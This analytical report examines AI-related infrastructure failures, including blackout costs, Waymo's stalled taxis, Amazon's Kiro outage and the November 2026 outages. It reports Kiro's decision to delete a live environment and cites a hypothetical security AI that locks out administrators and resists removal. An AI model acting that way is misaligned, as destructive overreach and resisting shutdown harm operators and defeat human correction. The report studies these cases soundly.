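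GovAI's estimate works out to about $143 per person per day. If all 50 million people in the 2003 blackout had gone without power for 29 hours, a $6 billion loss would be about $100 per person per day in 2003 dollars, so the estimate is fairly consistent with the losses from that blackout.

Lloyd's estimates a much higher cost for its attack scenario. As Fortune (2015) reports it, hackers disable 50 of almost 700 generators in the north-eastern United States, causing a blackout of about four days and losses of $243 billion. The Council on Foreign Relations puts the number of people without power at 93 million. That comes to about $650 per person per day, more than four times GovAI's rate. Some of the difference may arise because the studies count different indirect losses. In the extreme version, with twice as many generators disabled, the total loss is more than four times larger. If that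 is right, a fault in 100 generators could be far worse than two separate faults in 50 generators each.

All these figures need wide margins of error. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University warn that many studies of attacks on grids use artificial or outdated networks, and that differences in how they simulate processes such as load shedding often produce conflicting results. They also note that most studies start from normal conditions, although weaknesses often appear when a grid is already under stress.

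GovAI's estimate of scale also applies to accidents, because a city without power loses the same output whatever caused the blackout. The estimate of duration applies less well. An attacker who wants to keep 100 million people without power for a week can damage equipment that takes a long time to replace, or bring the grid down again whenever engineers restart it. GovAI considers both methods. After a malfunction, staff can disconnect the faulty model and restore power without anyone working against them.

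Restoring power is difficult even without an attacker. Power Peak Digest reports that some early attempts in Spain and Portugal failed and certain lines repeatedly disconnected. Engineers had to start isolated power stations, build small working grids around them and then join those grids together. By 15:30, three hours after the collapse, Spain had eight of these small grids. Hydroelectric plants and power from France and Morocco also helped, according to ACER's *Expert panel to investigate blackout in Portugal and Spain*, a notice from the European energy regulators' agency. If a shared fault had also blacked out France and Morocco, they couldn't have supplied that power, so a common-mode failure could lengthen a blackout as well as widen it.

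GovAI thinks the $100 billion attack would be very difficult, mainly because the attackers would have to coordinate several kinds of skill against dozens or hundreds of targets. An accident needs no coordination if the same model already runs at hundreds of sites. Fear of retaliation, which GovAI thinks restrains the most capable states, also has no bearing on a software fault. A widespread accident could therefore happen more easily than a widespread attack, but it would be less likely to last a week because no opponent would be prolonging it.

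An accident could still last for days if the model damaged large transformers before their protection disconnected them. It could also last that long if staff didn't realise the model had caused the accident and restarted the grid with it still in control, or if the model was so widely embedded that nobody could remove it quickly.

Stix and colleagues include a scenario of the last kind, from an earlier study by Kalra and Boudreaux. Companies rapidly adopt a security AI because it reduces incidents. In 2028 it starts to pursue "perfect security", flooding staff with alerts and revoking administrators' access until the systems it protects can barely function. Staff take those systems offline, but the AI is embedded in firmware and backups and resists removal. The early part could be an ordinary malfunction with a badly chosen objective. The failure becomes a loss of control, and hard to end,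 once the AI resists removal.

Stix and colleagues estimated the cost of the scenario by scaling up the damage from Hurricanes Sandy and Maria as if each storm had hit the whole United States. They call this a rough calculation, and it probably overstates the cost of a software failure because hurricanes also destroy houses and roads.

A malfunction that causes $1 billion to $10 billion of damage looks plausible wherever AI directly controls enough equipment, since simpler faults have already caused losses of that size. A $100 billion accident would probably require a fault shared by many companies and a restoration that also went wrong. GovAI reaches a similar view about attacks. It considers the $100 billion scenario a poor trigger for costly safeguards and thinks a $10 billion threshold may be more useful. The number of deaths is harder to infer from the financial damage, because a blackout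 of a few gigawatts in severe cold could kill more people than a much larger one on a mild day.

### The Gartner forecast

In February 2026, the consultancy Gartner predicted that misconfigured AI will shut down national critical infrastructure in a G20 country by 2028. Its press release gives no method or probability, and no past cases that could be used to estimate one.

Gartner also doesn't specify what would count as fulfilling its prediction. If stopping one city's water pumps for an afternoon is enough, the prediction could easily come true, given how many utilities the G20 countries have. If it requires a national blackout, AI would need direct control over far more equipment than the evidence so far shows it has. Gartner's example covers both possibilities, with customers losing power "across entire regions or even countries". Gartner also asserts that modern grids rely on AI to balance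 supply and demand in real time. Swissgrid's tool does part of that job, but one example doesn't show that the practice is widespread.

A crude calculation gives some idea of the odds on the stricter reading. If each of the G20's 19 original member countries suffers a national-scale shutdown once in 20 years, there will be about one a year among them, or about two between the forecast and the start of 2028. If misconfigured AI causes one in 20 of these shutdowns, the forecast has roughly a 10% chance of coming true. If it causes one in 100, the chance is about 2%. These inputs are guesses, but AI would have to cause a much larger share of shutdowns to make the event likely.

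Gartner's advice is better than its forecast. It recommends testing changes on a full-scale simulation of the system, monitoring them in real time with a way to reverse them, and giving authorised operators an override. An override can't stop a failure that develops faster than people can react, as the calculation of the grid's frequency showed, and nobody could have used one during the last 13 seconds of the Iberian collapse. It would be much more useful in the following hours, when engineers need to be sure that the model can't interfere with the restart.

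## What the incidents of 2025 and 2026 show

Investigators have not traced any large failure of physical infrastructure described here to an AI error. The closest case is a traffic jam in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut left driverless taxis standing in the road. In the same month, an AI coding agent at Amazon took down a minor cloud service. A run of American outages in November 2026 caused far more alarm. No one has found a link between AI and the two largest, though AI may have contributed indirectly to some of the others.

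### Waymo's cars in a blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut the power to about 30% of San Francisco and darkened traffic lights across the city. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but a car sometimes asks remote staff to confirm its choice. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that they sent so many requests at once that a backlog built up. Cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion. Waymo paused the service, told the cars to pull over and returned them to depots in waves.

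A backlog like this grows quickly once requests arrive faster than staff can answer them. To use invented numbers, if the staff can answer 20 requests a minute and the cars send 25, the queue grows by five a minute. After an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the next car to request help will wait 15 minutes. On a normal day, with ten requests a minute, the same staff would keep up easily. Requesting help from a person is a sensible precaution for one car, but all the cars relied on the same staff, and the blackout made many of them send requests at once. This was therefore a common-mode failure, even if no single car was faulty.

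The San Francisco County Transportation Authority counted more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. In at least 63 cases, someone had to retrieve a car by hand. At least three cars directly hindered emergency services, and an ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes.

These figures don't contradict Waymo's 7,000, because the company counted signals and the authority counted cars. One car could cross a dozen dark junctions and stall at the next. If each of the 1,500 cars stalled exactly once, at a signal, roughly one attempted crossing in six failed. The true rate could be well above or below that, since some cars stalled elsewhere and some may have stalled repeatedly.

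Waymo could settle how much its stalled cars contributed to the disruption, but it hasn't. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that, at a January conference held by California's transport regulator, the company admitted only to a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars obstructed first responders. The SFMTA, the city's transport agency, told the same regulator that the effect of the stoppages was difficult to measure and that preparing for the next emergency mattered more than precise attribution. Some of the difficulty is real, because with so many traffic lights out, the streets would have jammed even without robotaxis. Waymo names the dark signals as the main cause of the gridlock.

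People also disagree about whether Waymo should have foreseen this. The company stresses the size of the outage and says its confirmation rules had worked in smaller ones. In Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), the head of George Mason University's autonomy and robotics centre replied that "this is not an edge case," because California loses power all the time. The critics have the stronger argument. Waymo had foreseen power cuts, since it had already taught its cars what to do at a dark signal, but it apparently hadn't planned for thousands of dark signals in one day.

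Before Waymo published its account, Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, offered three explanations and labelled them speculation. The mobile network might have failed, the cars might have rejected the staff's recommendations, or the company might have had a poor system for prioritizing requests. Waymo's account fits the third best, although a staff shortage would also have produced a backlog. Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff would have had to free the cars in a particular order, which is hard if the software treats each car as independent.

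This was an ordinary malfunction, since nobody attacked the cars and Waymo could still direct most of them. The cars that stood in junctions failed at their task of driving safely through a city, even though they were following their design. In the language of functional safety, Waymo had chosen the wrong safe state, because a stop that is safe in a car park can be dangerous in front of an ambulance. Smith similarly argues that a car that simply pauses in a live lane may deserve a lower grade on the industry's scale of automation than its maker claims.

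Frontier risk lists would almost certainly not cover the case, because Waymo's system is built for driving and the harm was far below any of their thresholds. The state regulator had authority over Waymo, but even it left the conference without a count of stalled cars.

Waymo has since begun updating the whole fleet with information about regional outages, so that cars cross junctions with dark traffic lights more decisively, and is revising the confirmation rules. In the invented example, cutting requests by one-fifth would have stopped the queue from growing. But each request was also a safety check, and Waymo's account doesn't include how often staff changed a car's decision, so it is hard to judge how much the fix reduces safety. Any mistake in the update would also reach every car.

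### Amazon's coding agent

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, let the company's AI coding agent, Kiro, change a live system. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2026, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the agent had decided to delete and recreate the system's environment (the software and settings it ran on). A 13-hour outage followed.

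Amazon objected to the report in a public statement, blaming user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and arguing that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with a person typing commands. Amazon said the outage affected only Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers their spending, and only in one region. Kiro normally asks for authorisation before it acts, but the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected. Amazon has since required a colleague's review before anyone gets access to live systems.

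The two accounts are compatible, because the outage required both the permission to delete the environment and the agent's decision to do it. Amazon is right that a person with the same access could have done the same damage, but the risk also depends on how often each would choose to. If an engineer would delete the environment in one of 1,000 such jobs and the agent in one of 50, the same permission would be 20 times as likely to lead to a deletion with the agent. Nobody has published figures like these for Kiro.

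The category depends on which half of the story gets the label:

- **User error.** On Amazon's description, somebody set the access controls wrongly and the AI's involvement was incidental. The event is then an ordinary configuration fault and wouldn't appear in a count of AI accidents. Fixing the permissions and adding a reviewer is the whole remedy.
- **An agent's mistake.** If deleting a live environment was a bad way to do the assigned job, this was an ordinary malfunction, and the wide permissions let it do damage. It resembles the substation agent whose account could operate breakers although the utility wanted only plans. The developer would also have to test how the agent behaves when a destructive shortcut is available.
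- **Disobedience.** If someone had told Kiro not to delete anything, the event would count as loss of control on some of the broader definitions. Neither account describes such an order.

The middle label fits the known facts best. Amazon's remedy is still a good one, because a second reviewer could stop a careless mistake by either the engineer or the agent. But Amazon sells Kiro and holds the logs, so it has the most reason to prefer the first label and is best placed to apply it. To check the label, a regulator would need to see what the engineer asked for and what the agent proposed before it acted.

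The harm was small, and a billing tool isn't critical infrastructure. The case is useful mainly because the argument over it would be the same if the agent had deleted a water company's pump settings.

### The outages of November 2026

Between 12 and 17 November 2026, failures hit Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the bank JPMorgan Chase, the National Security Agency (NSA) and Apple, among others. "This is not a cyberattack," said Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *It's not fine*. Marcus Rogers, who runs a cyber forensics laboratory at Purdue, asked how companies could rule out an attack before they knew the cause. His question was reasonable on the first day, but detailed explanations of the two largest failures are now available.

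#### Microsoft

Microsoft 365, which includes Outlook email and Teams chat, failed on 12 November. Microsoft had installed an update in July on the gateway servers that direct users' traffic, and it ran for more than three months without trouble. But a defect in the update made parts of a Windows process wait for the same resource under heavy load, until the server ran out of processing power and memory. Constantin (2026) explains in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* that the company's load tests had used weaker machines with fewer processor cores, where the problem was milder.

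Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) lists three conditions that exposed the problem. Nearly 14% of capacity was out of service for maintenance, Teams traffic had moved to the gateways that also carried email, and North America was at its daily peak. If the load was evenly spread, the missing capacity alone meant that each remaining server carried about 16% more than usual. When a server stopped responding, its users moved to the next one and overloaded that too. At the worst point, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive. Restarted servers failed again under the waiting traffic, and engineers had to repair them in groups.

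Email was down for almost 24 hours. *Microsoft Outage Explained* (International Business Times Australia, 2026) reports that the failure affected hundreds of hospitals, surgeries and community services in Britain, and that some hospitals cancelled operations. It also cites an estimate of about $7 billion in losses from the Anderson Economic Group, a consultancy. That is slightly more than one estimate for the 2003 blackout in North America, but the figures are not adjusted for inflation and were probably calculated differently.

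Microsoft said early on that neither a cyberattack nor AI was involved in the outage, and its final report agreed, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026). Microsoft sells AI, so it has a reason to prefer that conclusion. But the mechanism it described doesn't require AI, and the description is detailed enough for customers' engineers to question it.

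The failure is an example of brittleness in conventional software. The servers shared a flaw, and the failure cascaded because the system that moved users off failed servers worked as intended.

#### The FAA

On the afternoon of 13 November, controllers began to lose reliable radar and radio signals, and the FAA stopped departures across the country for more than four hours. A newly installed router in El Dorado, Arkansas, was flooding the network with connection attempts, at a rate of 1,000 every four to five seconds according to MeriTalk. This destabilised old equipment and disrupted 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude traffic, though some radar and radio kept working throughout. Airlines and other operators cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, not all because of the ground stop.

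Reporters asked that evening about SMART, an AI tool the FAA had recently introduced to help plan traffic. *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* (Ryan, 2026) reports that SMART gives recommendations to controllers but has no connection to STARS or ERAM, the systems they use to track aircraft. Before anyone knew the cause, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said there was "no possible way" SMART could have had an effect. This was a reasonable kind of argument, because engineers can exclude a component that can't reach the failed equipment without knowing the cause of the failure. Bad advice from SMART might have put aircraft in the wrong order, but it couldn't have made a router in Arkansas send thousands of messages.

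L3Harris, the FAA's contractor, published its findings late on 30 November, and Bryan Bedford, the agency's head, presented his to Congress the next day. In Bedford's account, reported in Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026), an L3Harris technician tried and failed to install the router on 21 October. When he returned on 13 November, he didn't know that the main fibre-optic line had a fault, which kept the router from configuring itself properly. He forced the change through, and a flood of signals spread from a backup copper line. FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* reports that the agency's preliminary analysis identified improper configuration and a bad installation as the causes.

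L3Harris emphasised problems with the equipment. *FAA leader faces Congress* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the company found that two types of router were incompatible, that a recent change from copper to fibre had made this worse, and that the manufacturer should change its software. Each side's account favours itself. According to WPXI (2026), the company didn't explain why 68 routers of the same model had been running without such trouble. The faulty line Bedford described is one possible explanation. But a second router in Texas also malfunctioned, which is easier to explain if the routers themselves had a problem. Both accounts could be right, since a technician who forces an installation may expose a flaw that careful work would have left hidden.

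Neither finding involves AI. The fault was in ordinary equipment and how people installed it, so the incident belongs in none of the AI categories.

### Did rushed patches cause some of the outages?

The other three failures have much less detailed explanations, but AI may have contributed to them. Banks and government agencies now use advanced models to search their own software for security flaws. Because the models find a great many flaws and attackers have similar tools, staff hurry to install the repairs, known as patches. Some of those patches may have broken the systems they were meant to protect.

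Stanciuc (2026), in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*, traces the claim that rushed fixes caused the outages to a report in *The Washington Sun*, which cited three people familiar with private talks between bank executives, the NSA and members of Congress. Stanciuc's outlet hadn't verified it. Forlini (2026), in *A failure of implementation*, reports that a spokesperson for Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, separately linked botched patches to the NSA and banking failures. This may not be independent confirmation, since Warner's office could have heard about the same talks. Anne Neuberger, a former NSA official, said only that she "suspects" multiple patches caused the agency's outage, according to Business Standard's *US tech outages linked to rush to fix AI-detected software vulnerabilities*.

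The table compares the claim with the causes that each organisation gave.

| Outage | Stated cause | Could a rushed patch explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 12 November | A dormant defect in a July update | Probably not, because the update had been running for more than three months |
| FAA, 13 November | A router installation that flooded the network | No, the work replaced an ageing copper line |
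| JPMorgan Chase, 16 November | An internal software bug | Yes, if a patch introduced the bug |
| NSA, 17 November | Degradation during "scheduled routine maintenance" | Possibly, though the work was supposedly routine |
| Apple, 17 November | An unspecified internal update | Possibly, but nobody has said what the update was for |

Patching could therefore explain at most three of the five failures, and not the two best documented. T.J. Marlin, whose company sells AI safeguards, argued in the *Los Angeles Times* that so many failures in a week were too improbable to be a coincidence and pointed to a shared vendor, update or dependency. But the detailed findings for Microsoft and the FAA give separate causes. A shared pressure to patch is more plausible for the rest, since two companies in a hurry can each break their own systems in the same week. This explanation is also consistent with Clayton's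 later testimony, reported in Khaleej Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages* (2026), that officials saw no sign the outages were related.

The volume of patches makes the mechanism believable. Microsoft's monthly update fixed about 1,400 flaws in October 2026, compared with about 170 a year earlier. If a company installs every patch and each has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a serious outage, the monthly risk rises from about 1.7% to 13%. If less testing doubles the chance that a patch fails, the monthly risk reaches 24%. Real companies don't need every patch, and the failure rate is a guess, but the total risk can become uncomfortable even when each patch is reasonable to install.

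Companies might reduce that risk by installing fewer patches in a hurry. Josh Bressers of the security firm VulnCheck counted 100,000 publicly disclosed flaws in 2026, of which attackers were known to have used 1,363, or about 1.4%. But nobody knows in advance which flaws attackers will use. Google has also warned that hackers now use AI to study a published patch, work out the flaw behind it and build an attack, so waiting to test a patch fully gives them time to do this.

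Organisations sometimes disrupt their own services deliberately. In October 2026, researchers used AI to help find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. The American cyber-security agency urged organisations to install the fixes or take the systems offline until they could, according to International Business Times UK's *Is AI Making the Internet Less Safe?*. If a bank takes its website down for an afternoon for this reason, the outage is deliberate, but customers may not be able to tell it from an accident.

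If the patching account is right, the November failures came from how people responded to AI models that worked. The models found real flaws, as intended, and there was no attack or loss of control, so AI's role doesn't fit the usual categories. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's older idea of structural risk, which concerns how a technology changes people's incentives, describes this better than any entry on a frontier risk list. The cyber category covers attackers using the same skill. A developer could test a model for that skill, restrict who gets it, and still see outages caused by the defenders it trusted with the model.

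More detail could change the classification. Amit Shah, who runs an AI company, told Forlini that a model may find a flaw in seconds without identifying what else a fix would break, and that the person who approves the patch sees a recommendation but not the systems it affects. A failure would be an ordinary malfunction if a model wrote the patch that broke a payment system, or told an engineer that the patch was safe, but not if the model only reported the flaw and an engineer wrote the patch. Nobody has published enough about the bank or NSA failures to tell which happened, or whether a patch was to blame at all. The Straits Times' *Patching in the AI age* (2026) carried a fair summary from Reuters, which said that the causes remain unclear but patching is likely a major factor.

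The outages may also have been worth it. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance compares patching to closing a cracked bridge for repairs, which annoys drivers but is better than letting it collapse. He expects the number of flaws to peak and then fall as companies repair their old code. Prevented attacks are very hard to count, but counting the outages without them would make the defenders' AI look worse than it is.

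### What incident databases miss

The two best-known public databases that might show how often AI malfunctions in infrastructure are the AI Incident Database, which a non-profit runs, and the OECD's monitor. Both depend heavily on news coverage, so they are best at recording harm that happens in public.

Waymo's cars stalled in front of thousands of people who could film them. Amazon's outage became public two months after it happened, and only because somebody talked to a newspaper. If an AI system at a waterworks sets a pump wrongly and an operator corrects it ten minutes later, journalists have no reason to hear about it. Rogers suggested that companies disclosed so little in November partly because they feared lawsuits.

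This makes trends as unreliable as totals. Suppose AI systems cause 100 harmful errors in infrastructure in a year and newspapers learn of four. The next year there are another 100, but a new law requires reports and 20 become public. The database shows a fivefold increase, although the number of errors hasn't changed. Mandatory reports, like those the European Union will require for high-risk systems, are still the best way to find the other 80, as long as the increase in reports isn't taken as evidence that AI has become less reliable.

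Databases can also overcount, as the OECD's did with the data-centre entry described earlier. The November outages could easily lead to the same error, because many articles mentioned AI and the failures together, often to report that officials had ruled out AI as the cause.

Large failures are harder to hide than small ones. A national blackout brings an official inquiry, as in Spain and Portugal, and investigators would probably discover if a controller had disconnected the wrong lines. The absence of known AI-caused failures is therefore stronger evidence that none occurred for large failures than for small ones. It is weaker evidence about future failures, because AI has had direct control of little equipment so far.

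Even a good inquiry may miss an AI's role in a software failure. The cause JPMorgan Chase gave, "an internal software bug", could describe code written by a person or by a coding agent. Unless investigators ask who or what wrote the faulty line, and the company has kept records that show it, an AI's mistake will be recorded as an ordinary software failure.
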